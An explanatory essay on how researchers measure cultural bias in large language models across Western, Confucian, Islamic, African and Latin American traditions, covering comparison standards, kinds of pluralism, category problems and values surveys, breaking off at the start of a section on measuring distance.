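# Measuring cultural bias in large language models across Western, Eastern, Islamic, African and Latin American intellectual traditions

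## Traditions, cultures and language models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to ask about right and wrong, religion, history, and what they owe their parents. These people belong to very different intellectual traditions. An intellectual tradition is a body of texts, teachers, concepts and ways of arguing that people hand down over generations. Islamic jurisprudence and Confucian ethics are examples. Researchers who study cultural bias want to know whether the models serve some of these traditions better than others. They use "cultural bias" to mean a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards the knowledge, examples or values of some cultures over others.

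### One question, five starting points

Suppose someone types: may a community sacrifice one person's rights for the common good?

A follower of the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant would probably begin with the person. Kant held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, whether in ourselves or in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes this as primarily a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of other ends. A public benefit is one of those ends, so its size alone cannot settle the matter.

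A Confucian might ask how the people involved are related to one another. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a governor tells him of a man who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, an upright son shields his father and a father shields his son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* treats the story as a conflict between family loyalty and public justice. It adds that, in the Confucian view, people reach full personhood through relationships of mutual care and respect, which makes a lone individual facing an anonymous community an odd starting point for ethics.

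A Muslim jurist could turn to *maslaha*, or public interest, which the jurist Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (died 1111) defined as the preservation of religion, life, intellect, descendants and property. *Al-Maslahah (Public Interest) with Special Reference to al-Imam al-Ghazali* (Laludin and Ali, 2006) discusses his hard case of an enemy army advancing behind a shield of Muslim captives. The defenders may kill the captives only if this is necessary, certain to achieve its purpose, and in the interest of the whole community. But passengers on a slowly sinking ship may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the danger threatens only a few people.

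Ubuntu, the Zulu and Xhosa word for humanity, is the best-known name for a family of African value systems built on the ties between people. It is usually glossed as "I am because we are." An Ubuntu thinker might doubt that the two sides of the question conflict. An image from the Akan people of Ghana, a crocodile with two heads and a single stomach, illustrates why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics*, the philosopher Kwame Gyekye interprets it as a common good that contains the basic goods of each member, including liberty.

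The philosophy of liberation took shape in Argentina in the late 1960s, and its adherents start from Latin America's economic and cultural dependence on Europe and the United States. One of them might reply by asking who decides what counts as the common good and whether the poor are the ones who sacrifice for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Liberation* (2016) describes thinkers who repeatedly take the standpoint of the most deprived but disagree about who "the people" are, so the school offers a way to approach the question but no agreed answer.

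These five traditions do not divide into Western individualists and everybody else. Al-Ghazali protects the passenger on his ship about as strongly as a Kantian would, and Gyekye puts duties before rights but grounds those duties in the needs of particular people. Much of the difference between traditions lies in their reasons. Laludin and Ali point out that even jurists who reject al-Ghazali's kind of argument from public interest accept his conclusion about the captives, but on the principle that absolute necessity permits what the law otherwise forbids. A researcher who recorded only "yes" or "no" would score all of these jurists alike and miss their legal reasoning.

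There are four things to test here, and a model can do well on one and poorly on another. The first is knowledge, or whether a model can state al-Ghazali's three conditions correctly when asked directly. The second is unprompted mention, meaning a reference to a tradition in an answer to a question that did not ask about it. A model could pass an examination in Islamic law and still answer the question about rights with Kant and the English utilitarians every time. The third is reasoning within the tradition. Here the researcher supplies a new case, such as a city that wants to seal off one infected district, and checks whether the model applies the conditions as a jurist would. The fourth is the values a model reports as its own when asked what it thinks.

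### How a language model learns to answer

Why might it do that? Part of the answer lies in how developers make these systems. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs4All*, a review of language models across the academic disciplines, describe two phases. In the first, called pre-training, the developers feed the program an enormous quantity of text and train it to predict what comes next. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it,

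$$P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. A large model typically has somewhere between a few billion and several hundred billion parameters. Nobody has to label the text or write down rules of grammar. The model picks up grammar, and a good deal of factual knowledge, because both help with prediction.

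A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and behave in preferred ways. In one common method, people compare answers, and developers use those judgments to train the model to give the kind people preferred.

Either phase of training could skew a model's answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pre-training text contains 1,000 passages on individual rights and the common good, of which 900 discuss European or American philosophers and 20 discuss al-Ghazali. A model that reproduced those proportions exactly would mention al-Ghazali in about one answer in fifty. A model that always chose the most likely line of discussion would never mention him, even though it was trained on twenty passages about him. Real models are much more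 complicated, because the wording of the question shifts the probabilities. Mentioning a mosque, for example, makes al-Ghazali more likely to come up. But the example shows how a model's answers can be more skewed than its training text, and how a model can know about a tradition it hardly ever mentions.

If most of a model's training text is English, it is likely to be skewed towards English-speaking countries, because English-language writers refer disproportionately to those countries' laws, history, schoolbooks and philosophers. These writers also tend to frame moral questions in the vocabulary of those countries. For example, a model that has to answer in terms of "individual rights" against "the common good" is working within a division of the problem that a Confucian might not choose.

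A mostly English training set can still hold plenty of Islamic and African thought. Laludin and Ali wrote their account of al-Ghazali in English for a Malaysian journal of Islamic law, and Gyekye explained Akan proverbs in English as well. The share of English doesn't show how much of this material a training set holds or how good it is. Adding more languages would also only partly fill the gaps, because a program that learns from text can learn little from what people have said to each other but never written down. Gyekye draws his account of Akan ethics largely from proverbs, turns of phrase and an art motif, and remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that African moral ideas have had little of the elaborate analysis they need.

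Post-training adds the influence of different people, those who write the guidelines and judge the answers. If they come mostly from a few countries, a reply that seems balanced and sensible to them may seem parochial elsewhere. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) attribute cultural bias to both the distribution of the training data and the preferences towards which developers tune their models. They also cite 2022 work by Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues, who blamed predominantly English-language training data for the US-centred values of GPT-3, a model now obsolete. This gives good reason to expect bias, but only testing can show how large it is in a current model and whether post-training has made it better or worse.

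### Traditions, populations and customs

Researchers use the word "culture" for at least three things: intellectual traditions, as defined above; national populations, which include everyone in a country whatever they believe or have read; and everyday customs, such as what people in a place usually eat, wear, celebrate or say to a guest. A test of one can easily be mistaken for a test of another.

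A survey that asks a few thousand Nigerians whether children should always obey their parents measures present-day opinion, not African philosophy. Most Nigerians are Christians or Muslims, so many respondents will answer with the Bible or the Qur'an in mind, and others will just say what seems right to them. In one debate within African philosophy, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that human beings attain personhood by degrees, through carrying out obligations to the community. Gyekye reports a related Akan idiom, in which people say of a cruel or selfish man that "he is not a person", but insists that such a man keeps his rights as a human being. Elsewhere Gyekye has defended a moderate communitarianism that gives rights and community equal recognition, and critics have answered that it ends up repeating the radical view he meant to correct. The percentage of Nigerians who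 would side with Menkiti is interesting, but a test of whether a model can handle African philosophy should check whether it can follow this debate.

Gyekye distinguishes the moral beliefs a people lives by from the reflections of its moral thinkers, but he uses "African ethics" for both because, in his view, the thinkers are clarifying what the people already believe. That seems right for a tradition expressed largely in proverbs, since what ordinary speakers say is part of its source material. However, a proverb comes with a use and an interpretation, which an "agree" response on a survey lacks.

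Traditions also cross national borders. Schoolchildren in several Asian societies memorised the Chinese classics for centuries, so Confucian ethics cannot be identified with a single national sample. The philosophers of liberation drew partly on European thinkers, including Marx, Heidegger and Levinas, in their critique of European dominance, so the labels "Latin American" and "Western" overlap. There is disagreement within traditions too. Scholars still dispute whether ritual, in the *Analects*, is a means of cultivating *ren* (roughly, humane excellence) or is what *ren* consists in. According to Laludin and Ali, al-Ghazali let jurists rule on the basis of public needs as well as strict necessities in an earlier book, but only on the basis of necessities in a later one. An answer key with a single "Confucian view" or "Islamic view" therefore omits some of the positions held within that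 tradition.

The acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) describes populations rather than intellectual traditions. It refers to the societies that psychology and language models draw on most. When a researcher finds that a model answers like people in WEIRD countries, the comparison is with survey respondents in countries such as Sweden or the United States, very few of whom follow Kant's philosophy.

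Knowing a culture's customs is different from knowing its intellectual traditions. BLEnD (Myung et al., 2024) tests knowledge of customs with 52,600 question-and-answer pairs about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages, on topics such as food and traditions. This is worth testing because a model that gets local customs wrong is a less useful assistant there. But a question about what people in Beijing eat in the morning does not measure knowledge of Confucian thought, since a model could answer it correctly without having been trained on any of the *Analects*.

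Custom and intellectual tradition also sometimes overlap in Confucianism, because Confucians take manners seriously. In one passage of the *Analects*, Confucius accepts the new fashion for a silk ceremonial cap in place of the traditional linen one, which cost more. But he still bows to the ruler before climbing the stairs to the dais, although the new habit is to bow afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the likely reason, which is that climbing first expresses the wrong attitude by presuming a permission the ruler has not granted. Asking a model which cap people wore would test its knowledge of custom, while asking why Confucius accepted the new cap but not the new way of bowing would test its knowledge of the tradition.

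### Kinds of test

Most of the evidence on cultural bias comes from benchmarks and audits. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. An audit is an outside examination of how a model or a benchmark behaves. It may have no right answers to score against, as with the question about rights and the common good.

The form of the reply also matters. Many benchmarks offer a set of options, which makes scoring easy, but Mushtaq and colleagues object that predefined options leave no room for nuance or for views the designer did not think of. The alternative is an open answer, which the model writes freely. Open answers are closer to what people get from a chatbot, but they all have to be read. When there are thousands, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies or scores another model's answers. This is convenient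 but slightly worrying, because the judge learned from much the same kind of text as the model under test. If little of that text discusses the philosophy of liberation, the judge may fail to recognise it in an answer.

Questionnaire studies give a model survey questions written for people and compare its answers with those of human respondents in various countries. In controlled experiments, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the order of the options or the language of the question, to see whether an apparent value persists. Exams use questions with right answers to test what a model knows about a tradition's texts and customs, and sometimes whether it can reason with them. Audits of open-ended answers record which traditions a model mentions, and which it never mentions, when the question names none. Observational studies of products and users examine what people ask the systems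 they use and what answers they get. All these methods need something to compare the model with, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

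## What fair representation of a tradition could mean

The right comparison for a model depends on which of its abilities a researcher is testing. Even in a single conversation, a model's results can differ across knowledge of a tradition, unprompted mention of it, reasoning within it and the values the model presents as its own.

### Four targets

A current model can probably write a good paragraph about Samir Amin, an Egyptian-French economist who traced the poverty of poor countries to their position in the world economy. But it may not mention him when asked how African countries can achieve development. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, put this question and three like it to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. None of the sixteen answers mentioned Amin or the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. One named Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian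 economist who attacks foreign aid, but only to show that people disagree about aid. Sixteen answers are far too few to estimate how often such omissions happen. Still, lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because McKenna and Tshuma note that the models can write about African thinkers when asked.

A model can also bring up an idea and then fail to reason with it. For *Ontologies in Design* (2025), Haghighi, Landay and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard fourteen questions, once each. All four chatbots have since been replaced. When told to consider non-Western views, Bard described human beings as interconnected. But when answering other questions, none of the chatbots used any notion of a human being other than a biological individual. For the student, the equivalent would be an answer that summarises Amin and then recommends policies that make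 sense only if he was wrong.

A model's reported values are harder to assess than its accuracy, because it isn't obvious what a good result would be. A more accurate account of Amin's work is better than a less accurate one. But if the student asks whether the model agrees with Amin, a "yes" represents African thought no better than a "no", and a model could answer "yes" without being able to explain his argument.

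A model may not have a stable opinion to measure, either. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) had models choose whom a driverless car should spare in 640 versions of an unavoidable crash. When the models reasoned before choosing, they appealed mostly to duties and fairness, but when they chose first and explained afterwards, their explanations appealed more to good outcomes. Collecting only one of these sets of reasons would give a misleading picture of what the models "value".

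### Four comparison standards

Tests of what a model knows about a tradition usually compare its answers with the correct ones. There is no correct answer for how often a model should mention a tradition unprompted, but there are at least four possible standards: equal shares for every tradition, shares in proportion to population or number of adherents, what users expect, and what experts judge relevant to the question.

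Suppose a model answers many versions of the question whether it is wrong to charge interest on a loan, and a researcher finds 100 references to religious or secular thought in the answers: 30 Christian, 26 Muslim, 25 secular, 15 Hindu and 4 Buddhist. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), the world's population in 2020 was 28.8% Christian, 25.6% Muslim, 24.2% religiously unaffiliated, 14.9% Hindu and 4.1% Buddhist. The invented counts match these shares after leaving out Jews (0.2%) and all other religions (2.2%), scaling the rest up to total 100, and rounding to whole numbers.

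One simple way to measure the distance between the answers and a standard is to count how many references would have to move from one group to another:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |m_i - s_i|,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of references the model made to group $i$ and $s_i$ is the number the standard calls for. The half is there because every misplaced reference shows up twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortfall in another. The table compares the model with all four standards. The user and expert rows are invented. The users are people in Indonesia, which has a large Muslim majority, and the experts are historians of economic ethics, who would give extra weight to Islamic law and medieval Christian thought because both have long literatures on interest.

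| | Christian | Muslim | Secular | Hindu | Buddhist | References to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 30 | 26 | 25 | 15 | 4 | |
| Shares of adherents | 30 | 26 | 25 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Users' expectations | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Experts' judgment | 35 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Whether the model is biased, and in which direction, depends on the standard of fairness. Muslim thought gets six references too many if every tradition should have an equal share, exactly enough if shares should match the number of adherents, and fourteen too few by the experts' judgment.

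Equal shares keep small traditions from being overlooked beside large ones. Mushtaq and colleagues use this kind of standard in WorldView-Bench, where the evenness score is highest when every category gets the same number of references. But the result depends on how the researcher draws the categories. If the researcher in the example merged Hindu and Buddhist thought into one "Eastern" category, their joint entitlement would drop from 40 references to 25, although nothing about the traditions or the model had changed.

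Using shares of adherents still requires someone to decide how to count them. Pew Research Center recently changed its method for China and now relies on surveys that ask about *zongjiao*, a Chinese word for formal religious identity. By that measure, 10% of people in China identify with a religion, and the other 90%, some 1.3 billion people, are unaffiliated. The change alone raised the estimate of the unaffiliated share of humanity. The table has no category for Confucians, so a researcher who followed it literally would give Confucian ethics no weight, while one who counted everyone in China as Confucian would give it about 18%, China's share of the world population. Neither seems sensible. The number of adherents is also an imperfect measure of a tradition's ideas. The example uses the unaffiliated to represent secular thought, but some of them hold religious or spiritual beliefs. Judaism,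 at 0.2%, would get one reference in 500, which is far too few for any question on which Jewish thinkers have written a great deal.

Users' expectations matter to a company that wants people to find its product helpful, and researchers have surveyed users about when they expect an answer to bring in religion. But users can't expect a model to mention ideas they have never heard of, so if few of them know about the philosophy of liberation, a model could meet most users' expectations without ever mentioning it.

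Expert judgment seems the most defensible standard for questions like the one about interest, because it is the only one of the four based on what each tradition has to contribute. McKenna and Tshuma in effect use it when they list the African theorists that a good answer about development should have drawn on. Using this standard also shifts the argument to the choice of experts, since a panel of World Bank development economists would probably have written a different list.

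### Three kinds of pluralism

These standards set how much room each tradition should get, but not how a model should handle several at once. The model could present them all, adopt whichever one the user asks for, or vary its answers as a population does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names and defines each of these options.

They call the first Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They define a reasonable answer as one for which there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or with which significant parts of the population would agree. If $R$ is the set of pairs in which the answer $y$ is reasonable for the question $x$, then the window for that question is

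$$W(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\},$$

and an Overton-pluralistic model presents everything in it. This fits the target of unprompted mention, since the user has asked an open question and named no tradition.

Someone still has to determine which views fall inside the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support, but this brings back the problem of population shares. If a researcher polled the whole world and required 5% support, a view that only Buddhists held would be excluded even if every Buddhist held it. If the minimum is too low, the model may give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues propose that models state how much support each view has, but add that the models of 2024 did this poorly.

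In steerable pluralism, the model takes a question and a perspective, such as a school of philosophy, and gives an answer that is consistent with that perspective or follows from it. This approach suits reasoning within a tradition. If a user asks how a follower of al-Ghazali would rule on sealing off an infected district, for example, the model should apply al-Ghazali's conditions whether or not it would otherwise endorse them.

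To represent a tradition fairly, a model has to follow its reasoning as well as reach its verdicts. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models make decisions on behalf of organisations, reports that in one domain models were similarly accurate even though some matched the organisation's decision process much better than others. Similarly, a model could give al-Ghazali's ruling on the captives for another school's reasons, and then get the next case wrong.

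The third kind is distributional pluralism. A model has it, with respect to some population $G$, if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of that population:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

This fits reported values if the aim is to match a population. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) define cultural alignment this way in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They point out that some Danes oppose abortion, but that it is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States, so a model should reproduce the spread of Danish opinion and not a single Danish view. To elicit that spread, they ask models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, then compare the fraction in favour with results from large international surveys.

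Matching a spread of opinion is useful for simulating a survey but rather strange for giving advice. If 70% of a population think adults must support their elderly parents, a perfectly matched model would tell 70% of users that they must and the rest that they don't have to. Sorensen and colleagues themselves note that such a model would often express common but harmful opinions, and they ask whose opinions a general product like ChatGPT should match.

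The term "cultural alignment" is used for both of the last two kinds. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a popular use of steerable pluralism, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues treat it as a matter of distributions. Researchers often steer a model towards a country and then check the distribution of its answers.

A model doesn't need any kind of pluralism to answer factual questions about a tradition. For example, whether al-Ghazali required the danger to threaten the whole community depends on what he wrote.

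Improving a model on one kind of pluralism may not help with another. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence, from models available by early 2024, that standard post-training might reduce distributional pluralism. Later researchers have trained directly for the first kind. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views by itself, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with smaller ones representing particular communities and another to summarise their views. Training the single model this way might well produce more even-handed essays, but it gives no particular reason to expect better legal reasoning or a closer match to Danish opinion.

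### Problems with the five-way list

Counting traditions requires a list of them. Mushtaq and colleagues name Western, Eastern, Islamic, African and Latin American perspectives, and their full scheme adds South Asian, Indigenous and "Others". They reasonably describe the scheme as practical and not exhaustive. But the five main labels combine two compass points, one religion and two regions, so they were bound to overlap.

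The populations associated with these traditions overlap heavily. Fifty-nine percent of the world's Muslims live in the Asia-Pacific region and 18% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *3. Muslim population change* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025). A researcher using population shares would have to count the 369 million Muslims in sub-Saharan Africa as Islamic, as African, or as both.

Individual thinkers are just as awkward to place:

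- Averroes (Ibn Rushd) was a twelfth-century judge in Islamic courts, born in Córdoba in what is now Spain. He wrote commentaries on Aristotle in Arabic, and scholars in medieval European universities relied on them in Latin translation. A passage from them could count as Islamic or Western, and it is hard to say what would make either label wrong.
- A Nigerian Muslim jurist is hardly an exotic case, since Pew Research Center puts Nigeria's population at 56.1% Muslim. Such a jurist would typically follow the Maliki school, which began in Medina, and might also take account of local custom. "African" and "Islamic" both fit.
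- Paulo Freire, the Brazilian author of *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, appears under "Latin American" in Mushtaq and colleagues' scheme. But Freire drew heavily on Hegel, Marx and Christian thought.

If an answer cites three thinkers or schools that each fit more than one tradition, an LLM judge that had to pick one label for each might choose Islamic, African and Latin American, or Western, Islamic and Western. The same answer would then look culturally broad under the first set of labels and biased towards the West under the second. Letting the judge apply several labels would help, but it would be better to record the thinker or school and leave the grouping until afterwards, so that other researchers can regroup the same data.

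The boundary between "Islamic" and "Western" is disputed. In *Unity in Multiplexity*, the sociologist Recep Şentürk argues that Islamic law belongs to the Western legal tradition because Islam shares its Abrahamic origins with Judaism and Christianity. This is a minority view in legal history, but it is awkward for WorldView-Bench because Mushtaq and colleagues take their theoretical framework from Şentürk.

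Categories of moral theory cause similar problems. Samway and colleagues sort models' reasons into sixteen types and assign each type either to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, or to deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They acknowledge that these are only two perspectives among many. In al-Ghazali's two hard cases, a judge using these types would probably classify his permission to kill the captives as "maximise the number of lives", a consequentialist type, and his refusal to allow a passenger to be thrown overboard as a matter of duty. Al-Ghazali would appear to have switched moral theories between cases, although he reached both rulings by applying a single set of conditions.

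### Disagreement and slogans

Even a perfect list of traditions would include some with internal disagreements. Sunni Islam's four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, differ on whether an adult woman may contract her own marriage. The dominant Hanafi view allows it, while the other three schools generally require a guardian to act for her. The answer "Islam requires a guardian" would therefore misinform anyone who follows the Hanafi view. To evaluate a model on such questions, researchers must either ask about a named school or expect the answer to report the disagreement. They must then choose whether to weight the schools equally or by number of adherents, the same choice they face between traditions.

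Disagreements within the Islamic tradition concern how to find the truth, as well as particular rulings. Şentürk (2023), in *Multiplexity*, retells a story in which the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II commissioned the Persian scholar Jami to write a treatise adjudicating between the philosophers, the theologians and the Sufis. Philosophers and theologians gave priority to logical reasoning, while Sufis preferred spiritual experience to rational proof. Asking a model for "the Islamic view" of knowledge means asking it to settle this dispute.

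Short descriptions of broad traditions usually reduce them to slogans. Mushtaq and colleagues' one-line description of "Eastern" thought lists collectivism, harmony and respect for tradition, with Confucianism, Taoism and Buddhism as its sources. Yet early Taoist texts ridicule Confucian ritual, and the Buddha left his family to become a wandering ascetic. Their description of "Western" thought lists individualism, democracy and human rights, although Plato criticized democracy. A judge that works from such descriptions may reward a model for using the word "harmony" and miss an actual Taoist argument.

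Chatbots have shown the same habit, but not with every tradition. Haghighi and colleagues found that the four chatbots they studied tended to list Western schools of thought separately, such as humanist or rationalist, but grouped others together as "African ontologies" or "Indigenous ontologies". The chatbots were sometimes more specific, as when GPT-4 and Bard both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth goddess of the Akan people.

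Ubuntu is especially easy to reduce to a slogan because "I am because we are" is so memorable. Sabelo Mhlambi (2020) treats the phrase as a claim about what a person is. As McKenna and Tshuma explain his argument, people become persons through relationship, community and mutual recognition, whereas much Western liberal philosophy starts with a separate individual who already has plans and rights. Mhlambi concludes that an automated decision can wrong people by damaging the relationships that make them persons, as well as by violating their individual rights. A model that mentions Ubuntu but discusses only individual rights omits this account of personhood.

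McKenna and Tshuma think something like this happens in fiction. They collected 96 stories by asking the four chatbots to continue stories about characters whose names suggest different South African communities. Stories about characters with Black African names tended to involve family sacrifice and hardship to overcome, while those about Afrikaner men involved plans, bursaries and engineering degrees. McKenna and Tshuma argue that the models portray African social life from an individualist perspective, with community as a burden or local colour, and they deny that the first group of stories shows Ubuntu personhood.

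The pattern in the stories is striking, but the paper presents its interpretation as only suggestive. It goes further in claiming that a framework built on Western data and ethics cannot represent the relational person of Ubuntu except as something exotic. The stories don't test this claim, because no model was asked to reason from Mhlambi's premises. There is also a risk of creating a new slogan, that Africans are relational and Westerners individual. That would describe Gyekye badly, because he defends individual rights as well as community.

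The Zimbabwean scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni distinguishes academic freedom, the freedom to express diverse ideas, from epistemic freedom, the freedom to theorise and develop one's own methods from one's own position. He complains that the academic world has used Africans as suppliers of raw data, which Europeans and North Americans turn into theory. Similarly, a model could quote a dozen African authors as evidence in an argument whose concepts all came from elsewhere. It would score well in a count of references, and only a test of reasoning would reveal the problem.

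### Multiplexity

Mushtaq and colleagues base their work on a theory of pluralism from outside the secular West. Şentürk translates the Arabic *maratib* (levels) as "multiplexity" and argues that classical Muslim scholars saw reality and knowledge as layered. In this account, reality includes a material world, a non-material world and the divine. Knowledge comes from the senses, reason and revelation, which Şentürk calls objective sources because people can argue from them in public. Intuition, dreams and spiritual insight are subjective sources, which have a legitimate place in private life but give way when they conflict with the objective ones.

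A scholar could write as a philosopher in one book and as a Sufi in the next without contradiction, because each discipline worked at its own level. Şentürk calls the opposite outlook "uniplex". A uniplex thinker recognises only one level of existence and one kind of method, as positivists do when they accept only observation and experiment.

Şentürk also applies the idea to societies. An open civilisation recognises others' right to exist, while a closed one tries to assimilate them. The main example is the Ottoman Empire, where Jewish, Orthodox and Armenian communities followed their own law in civil and personal matters, and the four Sunni schools operated side by side. Şentürk presents this as pluralism without relativism, because people can believe in ultimate truth at one level while accepting differences at another.

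Multiplexity gives researchers who test models a reason to count spiritual and interpretive arguments as part of an answer's content, whereas a purely secular evaluator might discard them as decoration. It also allows for the disagreements that a single "Islamic view" would leave out.

But it is not neutral. A secular philosopher would not accept revelation as an objective source, and people who do accept revelation disagree about which one to accept. The Ottoman example has a similar limit, because the other communities had legal autonomy on terms that Islamic law set. Şentürk concedes that some of the practices look discriminatory by modern human-rights standards.

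Mushtaq and colleagues' own comparison of the two outlooks is harder to defend, because a fair test of how models treat Western thought can't start from a caricature of it. They describe the uniplex worldview as rooted in Enlightenment thinking, often reductionist, and close to materialistic and utilitarian ethics, and the multiplex worldview as holistic, inclusive and concerned with virtue. This wording favors the multiplex worldview. The uniplex description also doesn't fit Kant, whom they name as a typical Western thinker. Kant was a leading figure of the Enlightenment, but he rejected materialism and based morality on principles that utilitarians don't accept.

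### Questions with right answers

Some people would object to judging models by how they represent different traditions, because they think a model should first give accurate answers and that rewarding it for variety will encourage it to weaken those answers. If a user asks whether the measles vaccine prevents measles, or whether the Holocaust happened, the answer is yes, and adding five cultural perspectives would make it worse.

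That seems right about such questions, and pluralists can accept it. Sorensen and colleagues reserve Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. Human evolution therefore qualifies on the evidence, even though too many people reject it on religious grounds for it to pass a test of near-universal agreement. The agreement condition is riskier, since overwhelming majorities have been wrong before.

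Multiplexity has more difficulty here. *Toward an Open Science and Society*, which sets out the related idea of "open science", calls for a more democratic attitude towards alternative explanations and an end to the exclusive focus on causes. Alternative interpretations of an epidemic may well help people live through it, but deciding which drug to give requires a causal account. Şentürk holds that religion and science complement each other and that neither should invade the other's territory. This works as long as their claims are about different things. When they make conflicting claims about the same thing, treating both reason and revelation as objective sources doesn't resolve the conflict.

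One reply to the objection is that everyday questions often mix facts with other matters. Whether a vaccine works is a question for medicine. Whether a Muslim may have the injection during the Ramadan fast is a question for jurists, and Kantians, Confucians and liberation philosophers might all have views on whether a state may compel people to have it. A good answer would be firm about whether the vaccine works and present several views on the other two questions.

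Decolonial writers add that a disputed matter can seem settled when only one side's theorists are presented. Their obvious example is "development". All four chatbots that McKenna and Tshuma tested warned that the distinction between developed and underdeveloped countries was simplistic, then explained it in terms of income, infrastructure and life expectancy. None mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment. Even people who disagree with Rodney can think that a student should hear of his argument. False consensus is therefore a danger as well as false balance, and a rule that protects against only one will tend to produce the other.

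Moral questions are the hardest to sort. Many people think that "slavery is wrong" deserves the same firmness as the answer about measles, even though no experiment could verify it. Non-Western traditions also make universal moral claims, so including them need not weaken such convictions. Şentürk traces a universalist school of Islamic law to the eighth-century jurist Abu Hanifa, who taught that human beings are owed inviolability simply because they are human. Şentürk adds that classical Muslim jurists believed all legal systems shared core principles, among them the protection of life, property and religion. Opponents of relativism include Islamic thinkers such as al-Ghazali as well as Western ones such as Kant, and they don't all agree on which principles are universal and which are local.

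### Measuring without neutrality

One objection to any finding of bias is that it only reveals the outlook of the person who made it, since every list, standard and framework reflects someone's standpoint. Sorensen and colleagues grant that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but argue that it can still be a fairer way to respond. McKenna and Tshuma describe themselves as two women academics in South Africa, one white and one black, and don't claim to be neutral. Such openness lets readers allow for an author's standpoint, but it can't show that the author's measure is a good one.

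Critics of Western dominance also have a standpoint. Lumbard (2024), in *Islam and the Challenge of Epistemic Sovereignty*, argues that criticism arising "from within a secular frame" cannot restore Muslims' confidence in their own ways of knowing, because that requires understanding how the sciences within Islam fit together. A secular and a religious critic of WorldView-Bench could both find it biased but want opposite changes.

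The four standards can still lead to the same conclusion about some models. In the loan example, whether Islamic thought was over- or under-represented depended on the standard. But if the model had made only two references to it in 100, it would have fallen well short of all four standards, which call for 20, 26, 40 and 70. A researcher could then conclude that Islamic thought was under-represented without settling which standard is right. Researchers can run this check on any set of answers by scoring them against several standards and several groupings of the traditions, and seeing which findings hold under all of them.

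## Questionnaire studies of the values models report

Researchers most often measure the values a model reports by giving it a survey that people in many countries have already answered, turning its replies into numbers, and calculating how far they are from each country's answers. Those answers come from interviews with a representative sample of people in each country, such as Jordan or Denmark.

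### The surveys

Most researchers use the World Values Survey, an international project that has surveyed national samples in waves of about five years since 1981. The seventh and latest wave has 294 questions on topics such as religion, work, politics and sexual morality. In one, respondents say whether more respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something they wouldn't mind.

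That question is one of ten that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to plot each country as a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is low on this axis if its people put great weight on religion, obedience and traditional family norms. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values, or roughly from caring most about economic and physical security to caring most about tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

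Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module developed from a survey of employees at a large international company, and it is still mainly a tool for business research. It has 24 questions with five possible answers each. A formula turns the average answers to each set of four questions into a score on one of six dimensions: power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), individualism, motivation towards achievement, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation, and indulgence. Some of the questions are strange to ask a machine. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) asked ten models about their state of health, and the models generally described it as good.

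Durmus and colleagues assembled a third instrument, GlobalOpinionQA, from World Values Survey questions and Pew Research Center's international polls. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), they compared a model's answers with those of people in many countries. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. Naming a country could bring the answers closer to those of its people, but the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes.

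### Measuring the distance

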